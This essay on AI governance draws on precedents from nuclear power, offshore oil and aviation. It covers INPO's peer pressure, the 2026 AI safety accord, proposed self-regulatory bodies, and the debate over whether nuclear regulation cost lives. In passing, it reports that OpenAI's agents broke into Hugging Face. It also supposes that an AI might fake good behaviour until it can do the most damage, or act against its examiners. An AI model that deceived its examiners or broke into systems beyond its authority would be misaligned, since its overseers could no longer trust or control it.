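INPO has about 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive. The utilities pay for it, and their chief executives sit on its board. Roughly every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced people from other utilities. If the team finds that the plant falls seriously short of INPO's standards, it documents the problem and its causes, and INPO works with the plant until the problem is fixed. Between visits, INPO collects performance data and sorts plants into four levels of attention, with nearly 70% at the lightest level.

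INPO also grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Rees describes how INPO's president would gather the utilities' chief executives privately and show them every plant's grade. Attendance is mandatory, and executives responsible for weak plants must explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it. These meetings seem to keep executives attentive to their reactors. Morris's company ran dozens of power plants, and he said he always knew what was going on at its two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal units.

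No law requires nuclear power plants to join INPO, but Devanney writes that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

INPO took on the job of making sure that plants act on warnings from other plants, which nobody had done with the Davis-Besse warning. It studies events at all the plants and sends out reports with recommendations, and its inspectors later check what each plant has done about them. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots also spreads warnings, but NASA has no inspectors to check whether airlines have acted on them.

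INPO's accreditation of training programs is the one part of its work tied directly to federal regulation. Panels of five people, three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, decide every six years whether to renew a program's accreditation. The NRC reviews the process annually. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. Most of the people who judge a utility's training program work outside that utility, whereas the FAA delegates to Boeing's own employees.

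INPO keeps its plant reports and grades private. An antinuclear group sued to obtain reports that INPO had given the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, partly to protect the agency's access to information that companies provide voluntarily. Confidentiality makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how demanding the grades are.

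### The record since 1980

In 1980, American reactors produced about 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. This share, called the capacity factor, was above 90% from 2007 to 2010. Emergency shutdowns, which a typical reactor had several times a year around 1980, became rare. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. INPO aims to halve, between 2020 and 2030, the number of events it regards as precursors to something worse. Jeff Place, the executive in Gallier's interview, said the industry had beaten the target every year so far.

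Capacity factors measure reliability, which usually goes together with safety, since a failing pump can both stop a reactor and endanger it. A plant could in principle raise its output by skipping maintenance, however. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Much of what INPO asked for therefore paid for itself, which made peer pressure easier to accept.

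INPO's share of the improvement is much harder to determine. Devanney credits INPO with a large part of the rise in capacity factors but attributes much of the rise in the 1980s to growing demand for electricity, after utilities had built more capacity than they needed. Owners also learned to refuel faster and less often, specialist companies bought some of the badly run plants, and the NRC's own reforms were taking effect. Every utility with a reactor joined INPO and answered to the NRC, so nobody can compare plants overseen by only one of the two.

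Camacho describes a 1998 study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effect on U.S. reactors. They found that its safety work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model can show how inspections might have produced the improvement, but the estimated size of the effect depends on what the modelers assume would have happened without INPO.

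People who have dealt with both bodies tend to rate INPO highly. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, called its reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", but he was also defending a plan to reduce the NRC's own inspections. A reader with plant experience commented under Devanney's article that his plant would fight the NRC when it had good reason, but would "bend over backwards to please INPO". He disliked INPO's inspections at least as much as the NRC's special ones.

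The Peach Bottom case shows the limits of this system. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Pennsylvania plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. After the shutdown INPO's president sent the company a scathing assessment, and its top two executives soon left. Rees treats the case as evidence that INPO's influence depended on the NRC. Philadelphia Electric had not responded to private criticism from other utilities until the government closed its plant.

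In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel and left only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC noticed it in time, although both inspected the plant during that period. The NRC had also let the owner postpone by about six weeks the inspection that led to the discovery. The neglected warning of 1977 had come from the same plant, which had received closer attention in the 25 years since.

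### What INPO relied on

INPO had several advantages that similar bodies in other industries may lack. It had only a few dozen members, so their chief executives knew each other and could fit in one room. The members hardly competed, because in 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly and state officials set their prices. A utility in Michigan therefore lost nothing by helping one in Ohio run its reactor better. Members also shared some liability through the Price-Anderson Act and their mutual insurer. And the NRC could close a plant whose owner ignored INPO, or many plants after an accident at one.

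The offshore oil industry tried to copy INPO after April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the worst offshore spill in American history. The government stopped all companies from drilling in deep water for about five months, which showed them that one company's accident could hurt them all. INPO officials spoke to the presidential commission on the spill that August. Morris argued that if the oil industry had had a strong body like INPO, companies would have shared the relevant lessons about drilling "long before" the accident.

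In its final report, in January 2011, the commission recommended a similar safety institute for the oil industry, in addition to stronger federal regulation. It expected difficulties because oil companies compete directly, guard their technology and might break antitrust law by cooperating too closely. It also wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. Two months later, the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

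The center collects data on incidents from its members, publishes good practices and accredits the outside firms that audit members' safety management. Unlike INPO, it does not send its own teams to grade every company and show the grades to the other companies' chief executives. Large companies that drill in deep water joined, but many smaller operators did not. The oil industry copied INPO's sharing of lessons but left out most of its peer pressure. Direct competition between oil companies is a likely reason, though putting the center inside a lobbying organization may have done as much harm.

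INPO now faces a similar problem with new reactor companies. Camacho looked at nine companies in a Department of Energy program for advanced reactors and found only one, Natura Resources, in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Three more said they might take part in INPO's programs, and the other four gave no answer. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

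These companies are more like AI developers than like the utilities of 1979. They depend on investors and have rival designs to protect, so INPO has been drawing up nondisclosure agreements in order to talk to some of them. The Department of Energy is authorizing the pilot reactors, and INPO's role in them is unclear. Companies that later seek the usual NRC licences will have to meet the federal training rule, which gives them a practical reason to deal with INPO.

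Their reluctance may not last. Most of them have never built a reactor, and INPO designed its methods for companies that run large ones. Five companies outside the pilot program that hope to sell new kinds of reactor, including TerraPower and X-energy, have joined the supplier program. INPO has also survived competition before. Several states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s, and many reactor owners began to sell power at market prices without leaving INPO. But by then they had been members for nearly two decades, and a better way to maintain a pump was unlikely to win them customers from one another.

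The NRC's plan to inspect plants less often is a bigger threat. Nieh has justified it by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO helped build. But if Rees is right about Peach Bottom, INPO needs a strong NRC behind it, so cutting inspections could make INPO less effective.

### Whether AI companies are hostages of each other

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Akhil Bhardwaj applies Rees's phrase to AI, writing that the largest companies increasingly understand they are "hostages of one another". He writes that they should follow the nuclear industry's example and regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

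Bhardwaj also describes a different kind of dependence, in which one AI company's recklessness may make others feel they have to follow. Utilities in 1979 did not face this pressure, because a careless reactor operator in another state did not take their customers. They could only lose from other companies' carelessness, so they tried to stop it.

There is good evidence of that pressure. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, in the legal publication *Lawfare*, cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee for new models. The company said it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas adds that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release.

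There is less evidence so far that one AI company's accident hurts the others. Other utilities had to shut down reactors within weeks of Three Mile Island, but no American authority stopped other companies from running agents after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that by late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions". Still, companies that can raise this much money after a series of public failures have little reason to fear that the next one will shut them all down.

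### Voluntary bodies and the accord of September 2026

AI's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. According to Thomas, every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it, and it coordinates its members' work on managing risk. But no law requires developers to join, the government does not oversee it, and its members don't send teams to inspect and grade one another.

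*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), an Oxford paper, draws lessons for the Forum from consortia in aviation and nuclear power. It argues that voluntary initiatives can use companies' expertise and resources without overburdening them. The two industries are good evidence for that, but in both, a regulator could ground the aircraft or close the plant. They therefore show what a consortium can add to regulation, but provide little evidence of how well one would work without it. The paper accordingly makes recommendations to national regulators as well as to the consortia.

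On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that a company developing frontier models should have:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
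- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The committee is the part of the accord most like INPO, which also tries to make company leaders pay attention. But each committee would hear only about its own company. The accord gives Google's chief executive no way to learn that Meta's controls are poor or to demand an explanation, and INPO's peer pressure depended on executives being able to do both. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and those meetings could develop into something stronger.

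Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Tom Wheeler's *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) objects that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they get. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it, and INPO's experience at Peach Bottom supports that view. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

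Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were already planning a permanent body, as OpenAI confirmed on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. FINRA can expel a broker from the business because federal law makes brokers join and a government agency supervises FINRA. Without that backing, the new body would work more like the Frontier Model Forum.

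The government might supply some backing later. In October the White House set up a task force to carry out the accord. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the agency that supervises FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* expects him to let the companies form a self-regulatory body and then consider whether it needs legal powers. The article warns that no one will trust six companies to define safety for themselves. It suggests including hospitals and banks that use AI, public-interest groups, and a national laboratory that could help decide what to measure.

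Smaller companies have a further reason to worry about self-regulation, because the largest companies may control it. Devanney complains that the big utilities control INPO and are not inclined to welcome new competitors. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that some competitors are already pushing back against the leading developers' plans for AI. A standards body designed by three leading companies could easily write rules that suit how those companies already work.

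Frontier AI meets only one of INPO's conditions well:

| Condition | Nuclear utilities, 1979 | Offshore oil, 2010 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | A few dozen | No | Perhaps a dozen |
| Little direct competition | Yes | No | No |
| Pooled liability | Yes, but small | No | No |
| A federal regulator able to stop operations | Yes | Yes | No |

Companies can agree more easily when a self-regulatory body has few members, but each company that stays out also matters more. If one of a dozen developers doesn't join and takes risks the others have agreed to avoid, it may win customers from all of them.

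### Creating the missing conditions by law

Congress could create some of these conditions. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, propose borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act. A federal body would certify developers' safety practices, and a cap on liability would encourage companies to adopt rigorous standards. But a cap by itself gives a company no reason to care how its rivals behave. In the nuclear case that reason came from the shared payments. (Thomas describes this upper layer as government insurance, which was partly true in 1979, but reactor owners now pay for it.)

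An AI version could also copy the shared payments. At $158 million for each of about 95 reactors, the nuclear total is roughly $15 billion. Six AI companies could match that by committing $2.5 billion each, which companies worth more than a trillion dollars could afford. The total would cover only a small part of the damage from an engineered pandemic, but the main purpose would be to make each company want to know what the others were doing, and $2.5 billion might be enough for that.

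Thomas discusses another proposal that would deliberately make companies hostages of each other. AI companies that chose to join a government-certified private governing body would get protection from lawsuits. If one member's safety failure led the government to revoke the body's certification, every member would lose that protection. He objects that the plan also allows specialized bodies with few members, where there would be little peer pressure.

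Thomas prefers to copy FINRA in full. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds of computing power, revenue and research spending to join a self-regulatory body, which could be the Frontier Model Forum. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The body would write rules, charge fees, and fine or suspend members that broke the rules. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, would take effect at once unless the agency reversed them, while major ones would need public comment and the agency's approval within months. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to complete further tests before release, and the body could suspend the model if the developer released it without them.

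Compulsory membership addresses competition by holding rivals to the same rules. FINRA does this for more than 3,000 fiercely competitive firms, and Thomas argues that a similar statute would let AI companies coordinate without breaking antitrust law. The companies would still compete on anything the rules didn't cover, and foreign developers could remain outside the organization. Thomas concedes that a dozen rich and powerful members would have great influence over their own regulator, and that FINRA has had scandals, including its failure to catch Bernie Madoff's fraud. But he argues that a supervising agency could watch a dozen companies much more closely than thousands of brokers.

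Thomas also thinks his plan could pass, since industry wants a single federal standard to replace state laws and safety advocates want enforceable rules. But Anthropic's October draft bill offered a similar trade, and several safety advocates rejected it. A self-regulatory body with real powers would need the agreement in Congress that other AI bills have so far failed to get.

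## The decline of American reactor building after the 1970s

People who oppose strict AI laws also cite Three Mile Island as a precedent. In their account, the accident frightened the public, regulators responded with rules so expensive that utilities stopped building reactors, and the country burned coal instead. Pollution from that coal, they say, killed far more people than American reactors had.

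The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied this history to AI in *Should GPT exist?*, written in February 2023, when he was working at OpenAI and some critics wanted to take chatbots away from the public. He wrote that antinuclear activists had tied reactors up in bureaucracy, on the principle that any reactor cheap enough to compete could not be safe enough, and that the result was more fossil fuel use and a warmer climate. Because the activists never seemed to doubt themselves, Aaronson distrusts detailed predictions of how AI will turn out, whether hopeful or grim. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, agreed with him about nuclear power but thought AI was different.

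In *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's*, Lang (2017) calculates that without that disruption, nuclear power could have prevented up to 10 million deaths worldwide between 1980 and 2015, and could now cost about a tenth as much. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) blame the 1979 accident itself for decades of stagnation, and estimate 2.3 million avoidable premature deaths.

### When the orders stopped

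The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts every American reactor order, cancellation and construction permit since 1953. These are the figures for the years around the accident:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
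| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Utilities ordered 129 reactors from 1971 to 1974, half of all the reactors they ordered up to 2003. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered 13 and cancelled 37. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 can't explain a 90% fall that preceded it. At most it ended the remaining two orders a year, though it may also have prevented a later recovery.

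The accident could have had more effect on reactors that utilities had already ordered. Utilities cancelled 124 of these, 53 before 1979 and 71 afterwards. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, similarly put 40% of cancellations before the accident. Some of the 71 would have been cancelled anyway, since utilities had already been cancelling about nine a year for four years.

American nuclear power kept growing during this decline because utilities were finishing reactors they had started earlier. The number of operable reactors rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990, and their output doubled.

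These dates weaken Poberejsky and Gex's argument that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet. They are less of a problem for Aaronson, who blames activists and bureaucracy in general, because the rules could have become stricter well before 1979. Lang also places the start of the trouble before the accident, since in his figures for seven countries costs fell from 1954 to 1967 and rose from then on. Whether regulation stopped reactor building therefore depends on why costs rose.

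### Why reactors became so expensive

In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, written with Nathan Hultman, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey accepts that the rules made after the accident raised costs and delayed plants. The energy economist Charles Komanoff had predicted these rules in detail in a 1981 book, and Koomey judges his predictions largely correct. But Koomey also cites the book as evidence that costs were rising quickly before the accident.

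Construction times fit a mixed explanation. The shortest construction time was about five years for plants begun between 1966 and 1972, rose substantially for plants begun in 1973, and peaked for those begun in 1974. Those plants may have been just far enough along in 1979 for new requirements to be very disruptive. Koomey calls this suggestive but not conclusive, partly because some utilities deliberately slowed construction when they found they did not need the electricity.

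Builders also caused some of their own problems. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, they rushed into larger reactors before learning from the smaller ones, and they started building many plants with as little as 10% of the design complete. Complying with a new rule costs much more after workers have poured the concrete. With a finished design, engineers could at least have seen what a change would affect.

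*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering et al., 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. American costs rose rapidly, but costs in many of the other countries rose much more slowly, and in some periods they fell. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. If that is right, something about the United States made its reactors expensive, which could have been its regulators but could also have been its utilities and builders.

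In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argue that the original paper used data selectively, for instance by ignoring problems with the French figures. They also object to its use of overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it took no time to build and the owner paid no interest. Koomey had earlier pointed out that France, Germany and Britain suffered rising costs and delays without an accident like Three Mile Island.

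The objection about interest matters a great deal. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion in equal amounts over the construction period and pays compound interest until the plant opens. The total bill would be roughly:

| Interest rate | Plant takes 5 years | Plant takes 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 15% | $1.5 billion | $2.8 billion |

The overnight cost, which excludes interest, is $1 billion in all four cases. An analyst who looks only at overnight cost will miss most of the damage that delay does, including any delay that regulators cause. This can make regulation look less harmful than it was and reactors look cheaper.

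The table also shows why nobody can divide the blame exactly. The most expensive case costs $1.5 billion more than the cheapest. The delay alone would add $0.6 billion, and the higher interest rate alone would add $0.2 billion. The other $0.7 billion arises only when both happen together, so it is attributable as much to the central bank as to the regulator. American interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, while new safety rules were slowing construction. Koomey doubts that anyone will ever know exactly how much blame the accident deserves.

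Weak demand explains the timing of the fall in reactor orders better than anything else. From about 1960 to the early 1970s, American electricity use grew about 7% a year, a rate that doubles consumption in ten years. After the oil shocks, growth slowed to around 3%, which adds only about a third in ten years. Utilities had ordered reactors expecting the faster growth to continue. They normally kept enough capacity to exceed peak demand by 15% to 20%, but that margin jumped to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and it stayed above 30% through 1984. Reactor orders fell from 28 in 1974 to four in 1975.

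Demand for electricity explains the decline in reactor building better in 1975 than in 1995. By 1995, utilities faced competition from independent producers, which a 1978 law had let into the market. Peter Bradford, a former member of the NRC, argues that this competition ended reactor building because investors rather than customers now had to bear the risk of a plant running over budget. Investors may have feared overruns partly because of regulation.

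The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by one of Lovering's co-authors, defends the conventional account that American reactor building ended because of the delays after Three Mile Island, which affected plants that made up about a third of the country's fleet. This explanation is plausible for the plants then under construction, but it cannot explain why utilities had almost stopped ordering new ones four years before the accident.

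More recent experience is just as hard to interpret. *Reason* blames repeated regulatory reviews for delays and cost overruns at the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which came into service seven years late and cost more than double the original budget. But Westinghouse, which designed them, also went bankrupt during construction. *Reason* puts the cost of complying with regulation at up to $60 million a year for an average plant. Spread over the output of one large reactor, that is less than a cent per kilowatt-hour. This is a burden in a market with cheap natural gas, but it is too small to explain why reactors cost twice what their owners expected.

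Regulation probably raised costs substantially, especially for plants already under construction. Koomey thinks the other causes together did more than the accident to prevent new orders, and the record of reactor orders supports his view. AI Impacts' *Nuclear power* describes the technology as a temptation that some countries resisted, such as Italy, which rejected it entirely. But American utilities are a poor example of such restraint for people who want to stop AI if the utilities stopped mainly because reactors had become a bad investment.

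### What replaced the reactors

The last part of the argument, that people died because coal replaced nuclear power, has the strongest evidence of any part for the direction of the effect but the weakest for its size. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied the effects of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) closing five working reactors in 1985. *Nature Energy* published the final version in 2017. The TVA shut three reactors at Browns Ferry in March and two at Sequoyah in August, and restarted none of them before late 1988.

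Severnini first compared the monthly output of each TVA power plant in the 18 months before and after the closures. The reactors had produced about 1,800 gigawatt-hours a month, and coal plants appear to have replaced all of it. The Paradise plant in Kentucky replaced about a quarter of the lost output. Near Paradise, the concentration of airborne particles rose from the 40s to the 50s, in micrograms per cubic meter.

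He then looked at about 56,000 births in counties with coal plants. He compared counties where the plants had increased their output with counties where output had barely changed, before and after the closures. This removes the effects of anything that affected all the counties equally, such as a national recession. Near Paradise, babies weighed about 134 grams less than they otherwise would have, against an earlier average of about 3,270 grams, and were born about four days sooner. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Coal-Fueled Power Plants Linked to Lower Birth Weights in Tennessee Valley*, the lower weights appeared only in babies born more than three months after the shutdown, as one would expect if pollution during pregnancy caused the harm.

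The result has some weaknesses. Severnini found no clear effect on birth weight around the other coal plants, including one where particles rose by about as much as at Paradise. He suggests that particles do harm only above about 50 micrograms, a level the air near that other plant did not reach. But only one county in his study was strongly affected, and something else might have changed there. His estimate of the harm per unit of pollution is also at least twice as large as those in epidemiological studies. And he measured birth weight, which affects later health, rather than deaths.

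The TVA had good reason to close both plants. NRC inspectors had found 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years, and a contractor hired by the TVA had concluded that operators could not safely shut down Sequoyah's reactors in an accident. The closures still made the air worse for people living near coal plants, a harm that a regulator will overlook if it counts only the risks of reactors.

Cancelling a planned reactor may not affect coal use in the same way as closing a working one. When the TVA closed reactors, it had coal plants ready and customers who needed the power that month. A utility that cancelled a reactor because demand had stalled did not necessarily burn more coal than before, although a finished reactor might have let it burn less.

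Based on official figures, the 71 reactors that utilities cancelled from 1979 on would have supplied about 12% of the country's electricity in 1990 if all had been finished and each had produced as much as the average American reactor did that year. If they had mostly displaced coal, they would have saved many lives. But this is a rough upper limit on the accident's effect, because the accident clearly did not cause every cancellation.

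The estimates in the millions require much more than this. Lang assumes that until 2015, costs would have kept falling and construction would have kept accelerating at the pace of the industry's first dozen or so years. Poberejsky and Gex start from a goal of 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, almost four times as many reactors as utilities ever ordered. Both calculations show what an enormous nuclear industry might have achieved, but they don't establish that lighter regulation would have produced one.

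### Looser rules for a new customer

AI companies now want reactors to power their data centers, and the government has begun to loosen the rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and to review all its regulations. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page rule that may be its biggest change to reactor licensing in a generation (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

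The change most relevant to Aaronson's complaint concerns small doses of radiation. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Under this model, giving one millirem each to two million people, as the Three Mile Island accident did, would cause as many cancers as giving 1,000 millirems each to 2,000 people. Because the model implies that every reduction in dose does some good, plants must meet dose limits and also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking account of cost and technical feasibility.

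Critics of ALARA object that it has no stopping point. A plant that already meets the legal limit must still consider going lower, and the more profitable the plant, the more reductions may count as reasonable. This is close to the principle Aaronson attributed to the activists. The NRC is removing ALARA. In POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026), the agency's chairman argues that the change replaces vague expectations with clear, graded dose thresholds and does not lower the standard of safety.

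In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the rush to build reactors compromises safety. AI companies want between five and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to 20 years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the 18-month deadline applies even to designs with no safety record. They also think the NRC has lost independence, because a February 2025 order let the White House budget office oversee its rules and the May order required it to consult the defense and energy departments about radiation limits.

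Guerra and Khlaaf defend the linear model as the settled view of international scientific bodies. Critics of the model point out that the evidence of harm is weak or inconclusive below about 10,000 millirems, more than twice what the most exposed workers at Three Mile Island received. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that recent critics have chosen studies that suit them, and that the rival models lack good data on people at low doses. Any rule for such doses therefore rests partly on judgment. The chairman's thresholds would be easier to follow, but they are not necessarily correct.

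We also won't learn much about the over-regulation argument from the removal of ALARA, because the principle mainly governs the doses that workers and neighbors receive in ordinary operation. Most of the lessons of the 1979 accident were about valves, instruments and training, and reactors would need those improvements whatever anyone believed about the risk of small doses.

Guerra and Khlaaf say the public is being asked to accept more radiation without a clear benefit, because the power would go to AI. But if companies build the data centers anyway, they may get the electricity by burning more coal or gas, which the TVA closures suggest would harm people too. Their stronger point is that a rushed reactor might have an accident, and that the public would then turn against nuclear power for good. In *Nuclear-Powered AI*, Martin summarizes an essay with Mike Kelly and adds that the government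 is relaxing AI regulation and environmental review at the same time. A mistake in one area is then more likely to get past the safeguards in the others.

The best-known project is at Three Mile Island. The accident did not damage the plant's first reactor, Unit 1, and its owner restarted it in 1985. Physics Today notes that it supplied electricity to more than 800,000 homes for decades and closed in September 2019, though its licence ran until 2034. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand were closing other reactors too. On the fifth anniversary of the closure, Constellation Energy announced that it would restart Unit 1, which it hoped to do within about three years, and sell the electricity to Microsoft for 20 years.

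Unit 1 ran for 34 years under the rules that followed the accident, and a customer with a long contract has improved its prospects more than any change in those rules has. But restarting an old reactor avoids most of the expense of building a new one, so it doesn't show that demand alone would revive construction. If companies start building many reactors, historians will have trouble separating the effect of looser rules from that of higher demand, because the two arrived together.

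### When the worst case is larger

The nuclear history still supports a modest version of Aaronson's warning. Caution can kill people when coal plants run in place of reactors that were never built, and these deaths are easy to miss because they happen near the coal plants. With AI, the victims might be patients who die waiting for a medicine that a better model would have helped find. Anyone proposing a rule should count such deaths among its possible harms.

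Alexander accepts all this but objects to applying it to AI. He argues that a faulty reactor or airliner fails in limited ways, whereas a faulty AI system might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage. His main argument is an analogy with gambling. Suppose you can bet on a coin flip at double or nothing and have a 75% chance of guessing right. Each dollar you bet becomes $1.50 on average, so betting everything every time gives the highest average winnings. But after five rounds you would have a 76% chance of having lost everything. Under the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the long-run growth of your money, you would bet only half your money each time. Alexander thinks technology is a very good bet that society should make again and again, as long as it never stakes everything at once. Nuclear power never required staking everything, since a country could survive another Chernobyl.

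If the estimate of 2.3 million deaths from too little nuclear power is right, and a severe reactor accident kills 10,000 people, rules that caused those deaths would have to prevent 230 such accidents to be worthwhile. If the danger is instead a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, rules that caused the same number of deaths would be worthwhile if they lowered its probability by about 0.03 percentage points. Even with Lang's figure of 10 million deaths, the required reduction would be only about 0.13 points. Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk of such a catastrophe as high as 2%, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths, in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions.

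This arithmetic makes caution look as if it has almost no downside, which should arouse some suspicion. Nobody can measure a change of 0.03 points in the risk of human extinction, and anyone willing to make up small probabilities could justify any rule. Supporters of a rule therefore need independent reasons to think that the catastrophe is a real possibility and that their rule would make it less likely. A test that delays every model without finding the dangerous ones would have the drawbacks of nuclear regulation without its benefit.

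The argument also applies only to rules meant to prevent catastrophe. Aaronson was writing mostly about chatbots that insulted people or made things up, and Alexander points out that he and Aaronson do not really disagree about those. When the harms are that small, AI is much like any other useful technology, and the history of reactors is a fair warning against banning it.

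## How far aviation, nuclear power and AI are alike

AI may differ from aircraft and reactors in ways besides the size of the worst possible disaster. The table compares the three fields on eight points that matter to the arguments from precedent.

| | Airliners | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Carrying people and goods | Making electricity | Almost any task done on a computer |
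| Product | Physical | Physical | Software that people can copy |
| Life of a design | Decades | Decades | Months |
| Firms | Two main makers of large airliners, many airlines | A few dozen utilities in 1979 | Perhaps a dozen leading developers, and many users of open-weight models |
| Source of harm | Mostly accidents | Mostly accidents | Accidents and deliberate misuse |
| Can act against its examiners | No | No | Sometimes |
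| Agreement about the risk | High | High on meltdowns, low on small radiation doses | Low |
| Worst single failure | Hundreds of deaths | A contaminated region | Disputed, perhaps unrecoverable |

A difference between the fields weakens an argument only if the argument relied on their being alike in that respect, so counting similarities and differences cannot settle whether the comparison holds.

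### Many uses and easy copying

Engineers who certify an airliner begin by listing everything it must do, which is possible because an airliner has one job, but nobody could write a complete list for a frontier model. People may ask it for computer code, medical advice or a sales letter, and whether the answer does harm often depends on facts the model isn't given. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. The email might be ordinary marketing or an attempt to steal an employee's password, and the model isn't given the information that would show which. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent email and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials.

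This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe for every use, but a weaker one to testing it for one danger. An evaluator can find out whether a model gives real help with making a virus without knowing what else people will do with it. Regulators could also certify a use instead of a model, as the FAA would if a manufacturer wanted to put a machine-learning system in a cockpit.

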